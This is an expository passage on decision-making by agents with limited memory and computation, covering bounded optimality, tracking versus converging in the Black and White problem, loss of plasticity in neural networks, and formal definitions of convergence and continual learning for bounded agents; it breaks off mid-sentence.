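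Tewolde and colleagues ran into the same limit. They built 61 test problems involving forgetful agents, some modelled on safety tests in which an AI system must not be able to tell a simulation from the real world. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. So the researchers used regret matching, the rule behind the near-perfect poker strategy, to look for policies that pass the "just this once" test. Regret matching found these policies faster than the usual gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and they were at least as good. The speed was surprising because the theory behind regret matching in poker doesn't carry over to these problems.

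Researchers disagree about whether randomness is worth the trouble in practice. The two-room example shows that its benefit can be arbitrarily large, and random policies have done better in several experiments. Van Zuijlen and Antunes search only for fixed policies, because these are predictable, and they cite test results that cast doubt on how general the advantage of randomness is. They also cite a proof that fixed policies with a long enough memory of recent events can come arbitrarily close to the best policy of all. In the two-room example, remembering one button press helps far more than any amount of randomness.

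### The best program for a given machine

An agent is limited by computing time as well as memory, and the world may change before it finishes choosing an action. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that artificial intelligence had aimed at *perfect rationality*, a standard no real machine can meet. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected value at every instant, as if choosing took no time. Researchers instead built programs with *calculative rationality*, which would eventually return the right action. They point out that a chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

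Their alternative is *bounded optimality*. Take a machine M and an environment E, and let L be the set of all programs that M can run. A program is bounded-optimal if its value V satisfies

V(program, M, E) ≥ V(other program, M, E) for every other program in L

The comparison covers whole programs, including the time each takes to run on that machine, so a program that finds excellent moves after its time has run out scores badly.

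Such a program always exists, because Russell and Subramanian define a machine so that it can run only finitely many programs. Each program has an expected value in the given environment, and a finite list of numbers has a largest member. The number game has no best answer because its list of possible answers is infinite. If a policy can use exact real-valued probabilities, there are again infinitely many policies, and in some testing problems no machine of a given size is the best.

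The driver shows how the best program depends on the machine. If he can toss a fair coin only once at each exit, his best policy is to drive on with probability 1/2, for an average of 1.25. With two tosses he can drive on with probability 3/4 and average 1.3125, and with three he can use 5/8 and average about 1.328. No fixed number of fair tosses produces a probability of exactly 2/3, so his average always falls short of 4/3. He still has a best policy for each number of tosses, and he has no reason to be dissatisfied with it because he cannot reach 4/3.

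Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of machine, using a model of an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. In a smaller, invented example, letters arrive 2, 3 or 4 seconds apart with equal probability, and the sorter has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. A quick reading program takes 1 second and is right 70% of the time, while a careful one takes 3 seconds and is right 90% of the time. If the program hasn't produced an answer when the next letter arrives, the current letter goes astray.

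| Program | Next letter after 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Careful only | 0% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Quick, then careful | 70% | 70% | 90% | 77% |

The best of these programs spends a second on a quick answer, then replaces it with the careful one if there is time. When the next letter arrives after 3 seconds, it does worse than the careful program would have done. But the sorter doesn't know in advance how long it has, and no other program in the table sorts more letters correctly overall. An observer who looked only at the letters with 3-second gaps might still call its behavior irrational.

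Limits can also change how agents should treat one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When the number of rounds is fixed, players without limits who reason backward from the last round will betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with a limited number of memory states can cooperate in almost every round, provided the game is long enough relative to their memory. They regard this as a bounded-optimality result that limits memory instead of speed.

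Knowing that a best program exists doesn't help much in finding it. Even if programs are only 100 bits long, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates, and the search has to work out how well each would do in the environment. An agent whose program already fills its memory has no room to run this search. The agent may also not know the environment, and then it can't calculate the values that the definition compares.

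Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but doubts that designers can often reach it. He expects that for any reasonably complex problem, the best program will be extremely hard to find, and any candidate will be hard to prove best. The definition also depends on which problems the designer expects the agent to face, and those expectations may be wrong. If letters began arriving every 3 or 4 seconds and never after 2, the careful program in the table would replace the sorter's current program as the best. Das proposes the more modest rule of using the best known program for the problems an agent would really meet.

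He adds that an agent with many tasks may not be bounded-optimal at any one of them. The time and memory that would improve its chess may be more useful for holding a conversation or ordering a meal. This makes bounded optimality hard to test on a single skill, since a program that plays chess poorly could still be excellent overall.

### Deciding how long to think

Weighing the cost of further thought before each decision, which Russell and Subramanian call *metalevel rationality*, itself takes thought, as it did for a satisficer who counted the cost of search. They add that this weighing is often harder than the original problem.

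Das describes the regress in notation from the economist John Conlisk. The original problem is P. Accounting for the resources that thinking uses turns P into a larger problem, F(P). But thinking about F(P) uses resources too, so the agent should solve F(F(P)), then F(F(F(P))), and so on. According to Das, researchers who account for these resources almost always stop at F(P) and assume it is good enough. Practical programs do well with crude versions of this approach, such as a rule that limits how far a chess program looks ahead.

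Bounded optimality ends the regress by having the designer, not the agent, choose the program. The sorter doesn't have to work out whether its quick program is worth a second, because the designer has already compared the complete programs. Any reasoning about reasoning within a program takes time like the rest of its computation and counts towards its score. Das grants that this leaves the designer with the problem, but thinks it more sensible to demand a hard calculation from the designer once than from the agent before every decision.

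Russell and Subramanian introduce a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, to make the designer's task easier. An agent's program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on large enough problems as the best program does on the original machine. The standard extends an idea from the theory of algorithms, where a method counts as optimal if no other is faster by more than a constant factor on large problems.

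Some programs meet this standard whatever the time limits are. For example, suppose a program works on a problem for 1 second, then starts again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on, always keeping its latest answer. If somebody interrupts it after 20 seconds, it has finished the 8-second attempt, while a program designed for a 20-second limit could have used the full 20. At any point after the first second, the last finished attempt has had more than a quarter of the time so far. On a machine four times as fast, the doubling program would therefore do as well as one that knew the time limit in advance, as long as more time never makes the answer worse.

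This handles an unknown deadline without reasoning about deadlines. However, the standard ignores constant factors, which can matter a great deal. A program meets the standard even if it needs a machine a thousand times faster to match another program, but an owner with one machine would still prefer the other program.

### Charging for thought

A designer can also leave the machine's limits aside and subtract a price for thinking from the reward. One version charges for information. Suppose an agent faces one of two equally likely situations. The action that matches the situation earns 1 and the other earns nothing. If the agent matches correctly with probability p in both situations, its actions carry 1 − H(p) bits of information about them, where

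H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a price of λ per bit, the agent's net reward is

p − λ[1 − H(p)]

Setting the slope to zero gives p/(1 − p) = 2 to the power 1/λ. If the penalty λ is 0.5 per bit, the odds of a correct choice should be 4 to 1, so p is 0.8. The agent then uses about 0.28 bits, for a penalty of 0.14, which leaves a net reward of 0.66. An agent that ignored the situation would get 0.5. An agent that always identified it correctly would also net 0.5, after a penalty of 0.5 on a reward of 1. Lowering the penalty to 0.25 per bit raises the best p to about 0.94, but p stays below 1 for any penalty above zero.

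Like the driver, this agent does best by acting partly at random, though for a different reason. The driver has no way to tell the exits apart, while this agent could always be right, but the last few percent of accuracy aren't worth the resources they take. A best policy exists in both cases, although this agent's policy is best for a changed objective, and someone has to choose λ.

Bits are also a poor measure of how much computation a task takes. It takes one bit to record whether a distant digit of π is odd or even, and one bit to record whether a battery is full, but finding the first may take an enormous calculation while the second may take only a sensor reading. A penalty per bit suits an agent that has trouble noticing or transmitting information, while an agent that is short of computing time needs a penalty on computation.

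Penalties of this kind may explain some of the odd ways in which people decide. Das suggests that the human brain may be close to bounded-optimal for the full range of tasks it faces, so that a shortcut that looks like an error in one task saves effort in others. He cites a simulated contest in which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein found that a satisficing rule matched or beat more elaborate statistical methods. This result shows that a simple rule can work well, but not that people use the best rule their brains could run. A theorist with enough freedom to choose the penalty and the range of tasks could make almost any behavior optimal, so the idea needs penalties that are measured or fixed in advance.

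In a learning program, researchers can set the price themselves. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, tested this on Atari video games. They started from DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of a table. Standard DQN makes 12 decisions for every second of play. The new version also chooses how long to hold each action, from the standard interval up to eight times as long, and pays a fixed cost for each decision:

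reward = game reward − cost of deciding

While the agent holds an action, it does almost no computing and incurs no penalty, so it can learn to decide often in busy moments and rarely in quiet ones. The regress doesn't arise, because the network picks the action and its duration in the same calculation.

Orenstein and colleagues set the penalty for a decision in each game equal to the average reward a trained DQN earned per decision, so DQN's total reward equals its total penalty. Across 46 games, with ten training runs each, the new learner averaged 3.6 decisions per second, while DQN made about 3.4 times as many. The new learner scored higher than DQN in 75% of the games. Its largest gain was 487%, in *Amidar*, and its largest loss was 30%, in *Demon Attack*.

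Surprisingly, the learner that was penalized for each decision also played better. Both learners made 40 million decisions in training, so the one that decided less often saw more of each game. Orenstein and colleagues doubt that this explains the gain, because the games where it cut its decisions most weren't generally those where its score improved most. Holding an action for longer may also help a learner explore, or help it connect a reward with the action that caused it. The same change still improved the scores of Rainbow, a stronger learner that already bases its updates on several steps at a time.

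The learner also changed its behavior when the researchers varied the penalty on computation. However, it controls only how often it decides, and each decision takes the same amount of computation whether the position is easy or hard. Because it uses a neural network, it isn't guaranteed to find the best trade-off between score and computation, even for the penalty it was given.

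## The Black and White problem: when continuing to learn beats settling

The forgetful driver and the mail sorter each have a best fixed rule, and once they find it they have nothing left to learn. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) describes a limited agent that does better if it keeps learning, even though the rules of its world never change. Sutton, Koop and Silver called this continued learning tracking, and wrote that people often think it matters only when the rules change. Their example is the Black and White problem.

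A simpler, invented example shows why. A screen is either black (1) or white (0). At each step, the colour has a 1 in 20 chance of switching, so each colour lasts 20 steps on average. The agent has to predict the next colour, but it can store only one number between 0 and 1, which serves as its prediction. Its penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the value of the colour that appears.

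If the number has to stay fixed, the best choice is 0.5, because the screen is black half the time in the long run. The penalty is then 0.5² = 0.25 at every step. An agent that keeps revising its prediction, replacing its number with each colour it sees, has a penalty of 0 on 19 steps out of 20 and 1 whenever the colour switches. Its average penalty is 0.05, a fifth of the penalty for the best fixed number.

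Copying works only because the next colour usually matches the last one. Anna Koop calls this resemblance between nearby moments *temporal coherence*. If a coin toss decided the colour at every step, copying would be wrong half the time and its average loss would be 0.5, twice the loss from settling on a prediction of 0.5.

### A walk around a ring

*Investigating Experience*, Koop's 2008 master's thesis, describes the problem in full under the name "Half-Moon World". The agent is on a ring of 20 cells, ten black in a row followed by ten white. At each step it either wanders or looks. If it wanders, it moves to one of the two neighbouring cells with equal probability and learns nothing about the colour. If it looks, it stays where it is and sees the colour of its cell. It never sees which cell it is in. Its task is to predict the probability that a look would show black.

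The agent stores a single number w, which it converts into a probability y:

y = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

A w of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and larger values bring it closer to 1. After each look the agent updates w:

new w = old w + α(s − y)

Here s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size. With α = 4 and w starting at 0, the first look at black raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.92. If the next look shows white, the prediction drops to 0.23.

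Koop scored each prediction by *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the colour that appeared. If the agent predicts black with probability 0.92, its loss is 0.08 when the cell is black and about 2.6 when it is white. An agent that converges settles on 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69 on every look. For each step size, Koop ran 30 trials of 200,000 steps and scored the looks in the second half. The second column below is calculated from the probabilities of the random walk, and the last two come from her experiments.

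| Chance of looking at each step | Looks that show a different colour from the last look | Step size | Loss when tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 8 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 6% | 4 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 13% | 4 | 0.45 |

Tracking beat the settled loss of 0.69 in all three cases, and the improvement was larger when the agent looked often. Very small step sizes gave almost the same loss as settling, because w barely moved before the agent crossed into the other half of the ring. Very large step sizes did worse than settling. With a step size of 64, one black look takes w from 0 to 32, which makes the agent so confident of black that the next white look gives a loss of 32. If the agent looks half the time, these losses alone would bring the average to about 1.8 per look.

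An agent that rarely looks has a further problem because it may have walked far since its last observation. Koop tried shrinking w by a fixed proportion at every step, so the prediction drifted back towards 0.5 between looks. This helped most when the agent looked on 20% of steps, and didn't help when it looked on 80%.

### Relearning Go for every game

The second experiment used Go on a 5×5 board. Both agents judged a position by adding up weights for the small patterns of stones it contained, then converting the sum into a probability of winning. They had far fewer weights than there are possible positions, so each weight was used in many positions.

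The converging agent learned its weights from 250,000 games of self-play and kept them fixed during the match. The tracking agent started every game with small random weights. Before each of its moves, it played 10,000 simulated games against itself from the current position, adjusting the weights as it went. Koop notes that the tracking agent usually trained less in total than its opponent, and never more.

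In one of her examples, the converging agent learns a high weight for a stone in the centre of the board, because a stone there is usually valuable. But in one position Black has to play near the corner to keep a group of stones from being captured, and playing in the centre loses the game. An agent that recognises only single stones can't store this exception alongside the general rule. The tracking agent doesn't need the general rule, because its weights only have to be right for the current game.

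For each set of patterns the agents played 200 games, half with each colour.

| Largest pattern | Weights | Tracking agent's wins as Black | As White | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 75 | 82% | 43% | 62.5% |
| 2×2 | 1,371 | 90% | 71% | 80.5% |
| 3×3 | 178,518 | 93% | 80% | 86.5% |

With perfect play, Black always wins on this board, so every game the converging agent lost as Black was one it could have won. With the largest patterns, it lost 80 of its 100 games as Black, so its play was clearly far from perfect.

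The tracking agent's lead widened as the patterns grew, which Koop found slightly surprising. If a shortage of weights were the whole explanation, the lead should have shrunk. She suggests that when the patterns were only single stones, even the tracking agent may not have been able to identify the best moves.

Koop also reports that the tracking agent took less than half the computing time of the converging agent, for example 9.1 minutes against 22.2 with the largest patterns. But she trained a new converging agent for every game. She could have trained it once and reused its weights in every later game, while the tracking agent has to start again each time. By the third game, the converging agent would have used less time in total.

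The two agents in the experiment also differ in more than how they learn. The tracking agent simulates games from the current position, as a search does, while its opponent chooses moves using only its stored weights. Part of the tracking agent's advantage may therefore come from simulating games during play. David Silver's later program used both permanent weights and weights learned during the game. Koop reports that against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, on its weakest setting, Silver's program won 5% of games with only the permanent weights, 18% with only those learned during the game, and 32% with both.

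### Learning how fast to learn

Tracking works well only with a suitable step size, which the agent can also learn. Incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), a method Sutton published in 1992, does this by keeping a fading record of the recent corrections to each weight. The step size grows if a new correction is in the same direction as the earlier ones, because they were too small, and shrinks if it is in the opposite direction, because they were too large.

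Koop tested IDBD on the ring with an agent that looked half the time. IDBD brought the step size from starting values between 0.1 and 10 to between 4.7 and 4.9 within a million looks. Fixed step sizes between 4.25 and 5.5 had given the lowest loss, so IDBD found the right range by itself.

Sutton and colleagues call the effect on performance dramatic, and contrast it with a small effect in a problem where the best prediction never changes. The size of the effect depends on the starting step size. Over the first 2,500 looks, a fixed step size of 16 led to almost twice the loss of IDBD starting from 16, and a fixed step size of 32 to almost three times the loss. IDBD made little difference when the step size was close to the best one at the start. In a world of independent coin tosses, it helped only when the starting step size was very bad.

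They see the Black and White problem as useful for research on learning to learn, where it is hard to choose a fair series of test tasks. Here the series comes from the world itself, because each crossing into the other colour gives the agent something new to learn.

### Is it learning, or just memory?

The tracking agent always follows the same rule, "predict the colour you saw last", and only its stored number changes. So perhaps it does better because it has one more item of memory than its rival, not because it is a better learner, and the experiment shows only that remembering the last colour is useful.

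If the settled agent in the screen example can see the last colour and learns one fixed prediction to use after black and another to use after white, it will settle on 0.95 and 0.05. Its average penalty is then 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, slightly less than the 0.05 penalty for copying the last colour.

The same change removes tracking's advantage on the ring. If the agent may use the colour it last saw, the best pair of fixed predictions has a loss of about 0.10, 0.22 and 0.39 per look in the three cases, compared with 0.10, 0.24 and 0.45 for tracking. An agent could learn those two predictions, stop learning, and do at least as well as tracking. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) similarly interprets the 2007 result as a case for tracking when the world is stationary but the agent can't see all of it.

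Even so, the extra input is extra storage, and Sutton and colleagues compared two agents that each had one number to store. Here the input takes one bit, which any real machine can spare, but a bigger world requires more. A town might have 1,000 streets, each with its own screen that rarely changes colour, and the agent might spend a long time in one street before moving to the next. To apply the remedy everywhere, it would have to store 1,000 colours. If it had room for only ten, it would have to overwrite the colours of streets it had left and look again when it returned. No fixed list of ten colours would do, because the streets worth remembering change as the agent moves around.

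With more memory, the agent can solve the town of 1,000 streets, but not a town with more streets than it could ever remember. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) calls for researchers to build test worlds of this kind. It proposes limiting how many bits of information an agent can carry about its past, and designing worlds where the best agent within that limit never stops taking in information and forgetting it. The paper adds that a changing world isn't enough to guarantee this, since some changing worlds may still have a best policy that converges.

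In Go, the agents already see the whole board, so showing them the last move wouldn't help. To store every exception, they would need a separate value for each position. There are about 10¹⁷² ways to fill the standard 19×19 board, far too many for any computer to list.

The critic can still describe the agent in the big town as following a fixed rule, this time for deciding which colours to overwrite. Any program can be described this way, including every learning algorithm. Whether such an agent has "converged" therefore depends on what counts as its memory and what counts as its policy, and formal definitions have to specify which is which. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) focuses instead on what the agent is learning about. In its example, an agent without limits learns about one fixed unknown quantity, while a limited agent has a target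 that keeps changing, although the world is stationary. The paper describes this as a subjective way of interpreting an agent's behaviour. Under any of these descriptions, the agent in the big town loses accuracy if it stops updating.

### Weights that never settle

Failing to settle isn't always useful. Gordon (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, studied learners whose weights may keep changing as a side effect of the learning method, even though nothing in the environment requires it.

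One of them is SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates an estimate using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, not the best one. Gordon considered the version that replaces the table with a weighted sum of features, much as the Go agents did. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random to explore.

As long as the policy stays the same, the updates pull the weights towards one set of values. But as the weights change, a different action may look best, and the new policy brings different experience that pulls the weights towards other values. Suppose one policy pulls a weight towards 1, but the agent switches to a second policy as soon as the weight rises above 0. If the second policy pulls the weight towards −1, the weight soon falls below 0 and the agent switches back. Smaller steps narrow the swings, but the agent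 keeps changing its policy.

Gordon proved that, with probability 1, SARSA's weights end up in a bounded region, though they may never converge to a single point. The agent can choose among only finitely many policies, so the points that attract the weights all lie within some bounded region. On average, each update pulls the weights towards one of these points, so weights that are far away get drawn back. With Q-learning, by contrast, the weights of such a sum can grow without limit.

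The proof requires the agent to keep its policy fixed during each trip and to shrink its step sizes under the same two conditions as Watkins and Dayan's theorem. It also covers the method that TD-Gammon, a well-known backgammon program, used to estimate the values of states, but not TD-Gammon itself, which relied on a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Gordon warns that his region is so large that there is little reason to expect good estimates inside it.

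### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A tracking agent must be able to keep learning. The single weight on the ring can always recover, because a confident mistake produces a large correction. Neural networks under standard training often can't. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). *Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn something new, so losing it differs from forgetting what the network already knew.

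They first trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, and then another. The pairs stayed equally hard on average, so a falling score meant a network had become worse at learning. On early pairs, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

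In a second test, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still practising the old ones. At first it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same kinds, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Reinforcement learning adds the difficulty that an agent's experience changes as its behaviour changes, even if the world stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a neural network's policy directly. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant learned to walk at the first friction level and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing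 in every episode.

This is the reverse of the Black and White problem, because continued learning destroyed a good policy without any benefit. The floor never changed, so an owner who saved the network when it performed best and switched learning off would have kept a robot that walks.

Most of the units in the failing networks had gone dormant. A common kind of unit outputs 0 whenever its input is negative. If training pushes its weights until the input is negative for every example, small changes to the weights no longer affect the output, so training stops changing them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists two other mechanisms, weights that keep growing and units that become duplicates of one another, and notes that the three don't always occur together.

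The survey also describes *primacy bias*, in which a network learns too much from its earliest experience. Many agents store past steps and train on them repeatedly, so early steps get used more often than later ones. In one experiment it cites, 100 rounds of excessive training at the start harmed an agent's performance for hundreds of thousands of steps.

Dohare and colleagues propose *continual backpropagation*, which trains a network as usual but also gives new random weights to a tiny share of its least-used units at each step. Networks trained this way kept learning in all the tests. On the walking robot, they added a slight *L2 penalty*, which pulls every weight towards zero, because the results otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

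They conclude that lasting learning needs a random ingredient of this kind. Their own results support this less clearly, since the L2 penalty alone, which isn't random, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 pairs of pictures. The penalty worked less well on the unchanging floor, where it made the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of walking. Some popular training techniques, including Adam and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

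A later method, *ReGraMa* (2025), resets units that receive little training signal, whereas earlier methods reset units with little output. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), which describes ReGraMa, criticizes such remedies for mostly altering the network without explaining why plasticity disappears.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the amount of random variation in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Adjusting how much the agent explores therefore also changes how well it can keep learning.

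Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. On the two harder tasks, methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust, and they helped more as the agents' observations became noisier. One of these methods, resetting parts of the network, worked better alone than with another, layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but could slow it in easier ones.

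In the noisiest and hardest settings, unstable training contributed more to failure than gradual loss of plasticity, which was the main cause elsewhere. The instability arises because these agents, like Q-learning, train on targets that include their own current estimates.

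## An agent smaller than its world: what has been proved about never finishing

In the town with 1,000 streets, an agent with room for only ten colours had to keep overwriting them. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue in a 2024 workshop paper that many real problems are like this. Their *big world hypothesis* is that the world is often orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't see the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state, so it has to choose sensibly with a partial understanding.

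This is a claim about how common such problems are, so no theorem could establish it. However, several groups have published proofs about formal versions of the idea since 2023. Their results depend heavily on how they define "agent", "learning" and "stopping".

### Why a bigger computer might not help

Javed made a stronger claim in a 2023 talk. According to *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a notice from Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, he said that for many problems the agent can't represent the optimal policy even with infinite data. He also warned that methods that work well when a network has more parameters than it needs can fail in a big world, and recommended algorithms that need little computation and keep learning.

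According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton's main answer to the objection that computers keep getting bigger is that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. Suppose a trading program predicts prices that depend on other trading programs. If its owner doubles its memory and all the rivals do the same, the program can store more but also has more to predict. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) applies the hypothesis to whole economies, where people differ in wealth and income and each has to forecast what the others will do.

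This reply works only if the world's complexity grows as fast as the agent's memory. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves a version of this for a decision-maker with a limited number of memory states, learning which of N possible states the world is in. If memory grows faster than N, learning approaches what an ideal reasoner with unlimited memory could achieve. Otherwise, the decision-maker ends up ignoring almost all the possible states of the world, whatever rule it uses to update its memory.

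For example, suppose the number of possible states, N, rises from 10 to 1,000. If the decision-maker has N² memory states, it goes from 10 memory states per possible state to 1,000. If it has 10N, it stays at 10 per possible state. In the second case, under a further assumption, its performance eventually gets worse even though it has more memory than before. The theorem doesn't establish whether real worlds outgrow real computers in this way, which is an empirical question.

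*Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) gives another argument, which doesn't depend on growth rates. An agent is part of its world, so a model of the world in every detail would have to include the agent in every detail, and that part alone would be as big as the agent. A robot with a billion bits of memory would need all of them to record its own memory, leaving none for the room. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory is also part of the world.

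This rules out a complete model, but an agent may not need one to behave well. The vacuum cleaner with a working battery sensor has an optimal policy without any model of its own circuits.

### Every finite agent settles, in a sense

In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), Abel, Barreto and colleagues asked what it means for a limited agent to converge. As before, their bounded agent has finitely many agent states. Its policy chooses actions based on the current agent state, and an update rule picks the next agent state from the current one, the last action and the new observation.

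In this model, the agent's parameters are part of its state, so when training changes a network's weights, the agent moves to another state but its policy stays the same. DQN fits this description, and so does any other program on a real computer, as long as its updates don't use random numbers.

An agent with ten bits of storage has 1,024 possible states. If it runs for 1,025 steps, it must occupy some state twice. A finite agent therefore can't keep reaching new states forever.

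Abel and colleagues propose two measures of convergence. One of them, *limiting size*, concerns behaviour. It is based on the smallest number of agent states that could reproduce everything the agent might do in its environment from time t onward. The limiting size is the value this number settles at as t grows.

Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 1 and button B always gives 0. The agent presses A once and B once, then sticks with whichever gave more. Its program has five states, because it has to allow for worlds where B is better. In this world it presses A, then B, then A forever, and reproducing that behavior takes three states. Reproducing what remains after the first press takes two states. After the second press it takes only one, because the agent presses A from then on, so the agent's limiting size is 1.

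*Limiting distortion* concerns performance. Each time the agent returns to one of its states, compare the reward it can expect from then on with what it could expect on an earlier visit to the same state. The distortion at time t is the largest such gap over all visits from t onwards:

δₜ = largest value of | v(earlier visit) − v(later visit) |

Here v is the expected performance, such as discounted reward. The limiting distortion is the limit of δₜ as t grows. It is zero if the agent's own state eventually determines its expected performance.

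In another invented machine, A pays 1 on odd-numbered rounds, B pays 1 on even-numbered rounds, and all other presses pay nothing. The comparison of four agents below uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Agent | Limiting size | Limiting distortion | Value from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, no memory | 1 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Always A, remembers the last payment | 1 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Alternates, starting with A | 2 | 0 | 10 |
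| Alternates, starting with B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent without memory can expect 5.26 before an odd round and 4.74 before an even one, but it is in the same state both times, so its distortion is 0.53. An agent that remembers the last payment has no distortion but earns no more. The agent in the last row has converged on both measures but never earns a point.

Abel and colleagues prove that both limits exist for every bounded agent in every environment. As t grows, there are fewer moments left to consider, so neither number can rise. The size is always at least 1 and the distortion at least 0, so both must approach a limit. The size reaches its limit after a finite time because it is a whole number, but the distortion may approach its limit without ever reaching it.

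So a finite agent always converges in this sense, but the theorem doesn't show that it converges to anything good. The theorem also doesn't contradict the case for tracking. The agent that copied the last colour on the screen needs two states, one for each prediction. Its size is 2 at every step, so by this measure its behaviour has converged from the start, even though its prediction keeps changing.

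In familiar problems, the two measures agree with ordinary usage. If an agent in an MDP settles on a policy that depends only on the current state, its limiting size is at most the number of states and its limiting distortion is zero. In general, either behaviour or performance can settle first.

Zero distortion doesn't show that learning has finished, either. In an MDP, a finite version of Q-learning that always remembers its latest observation has zero distortion at every moment, including the first, when its table still holds only its starting values. This is because whenever it returns to the same agent state, its table and the state of the world are the same as before, so its expected future performance is too. Abel and colleagues also show that a Q-learner with less room to represent what it sees can have a limiting distortion above zero.

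### Q-learning on a finite machine

They leave open whether any version of Q-learning with finitely many internal states can converge in an MDP in the sense of Watkins and Dayan's theorem. The difficulty is that the step size has to keep shrinking forever, so it must take infinitely many different values.

Suppose the agent uses step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and has eight bits to count its visits to an entry. The counter can't go above 255. If the agent keeps using a step size of 1/255, every random reward moves the entry a little, so it never settles. If the agent stops updating, its step sizes add up to only about 6.1, but the theorem requires an infinite sum. Any error left by an unlucky run of early rewards then stays in the table permanently.

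Finite precision causes a similar problem. Once the corrections are smaller than the smallest difference the table can record, rounding determines whether the entry changes. The open question matters less for an agent that only has to be nearly right.

### A definition of learning that never stops

If every finite agent settles in one sense, a theory of endless learning needs another sense in which some agents never settle. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel, Barreto and colleagues choose a set of basic behaviours, called a *basis*. For a neural network, each setting of the weights could be one basic behaviour. They treat learning as switching between these behaviours in response to experience.

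An agent stops learning if, after some history that could occur, it acts like a single member of the basis forever. A *continual learning agent* never does this, whatever its history. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents are continual learning agents.

Whether an agent counts as still learning depends on the choice of basis. If the basis for the screen contains only fixed predictions, such as "always say 0", "always say 0.5" and "always say 1", the agent that copies the last colour keeps switching between "always say 0" and "always say 1", so it never stops learning. If the basis also includes "copy the last colour", the same agent with the same behaviour matches that one member from its first step, so it counts as having stopped learning before it started.

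Abel and colleagues generalize this example by proving that, under a condition on the sets of agents involved, every continual problem becomes an ordinary one for some other choice of basis. They give two reasons why the definition is still meaningful. First, they conjecture that any definition of continual learning will need some arbitrary point of reference. Second, they argue that engineers don't choose the basis freely, since the available memory and computing power limit the networks they can build.

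The second reason is persuasive for somebody with a particular network in mind. For that person, saying that no single setting of the network's weights is the best way to act is a substantial claim about the problem. But the claim covers only those weights, and it leaves open whether a larger network, or one with an extra input, could stop learning.

The paper illustrates the definition with ten mazes that share the same cells but have different walls and rewards. At each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that another maze replaces the current one, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. The basis contains policies that depend only on the agent's current cell. Each maze has its own optimal policy, so no member of the basis stays optimal after a switch. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning whose step size shrank to zero, as expected.

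An agent with more memory could follow one fixed rule here, which is to identify the maze and then use the best policy for it. If the basis included that rule, an agent could settle on it permanently.

Under the definition, an agent must also match a member of the basis exactly to count as having stopped. An agent that presses A with probability 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on never matches a fixed policy. It therefore counts as a continual learner when the basis contains fixed probabilities, although most people would say it was converging on A. Abel and colleagues mention a variant that requires only behaviour close to a member of the basis, which would handle this case. They prove that, under the exact version, no algorithm can always decide whether a given agent ever stops.

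### Room for only so many bits

In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Saurabh Kumar and colleagues define an agent's *capacity*, c, as the largest number of bits its internal state may hold about what it has observed. The agent predicts the next observation, and its error is how far its probabilities are from those of an observer who remembers the whole history.

For a single prediction of black or white, the error is

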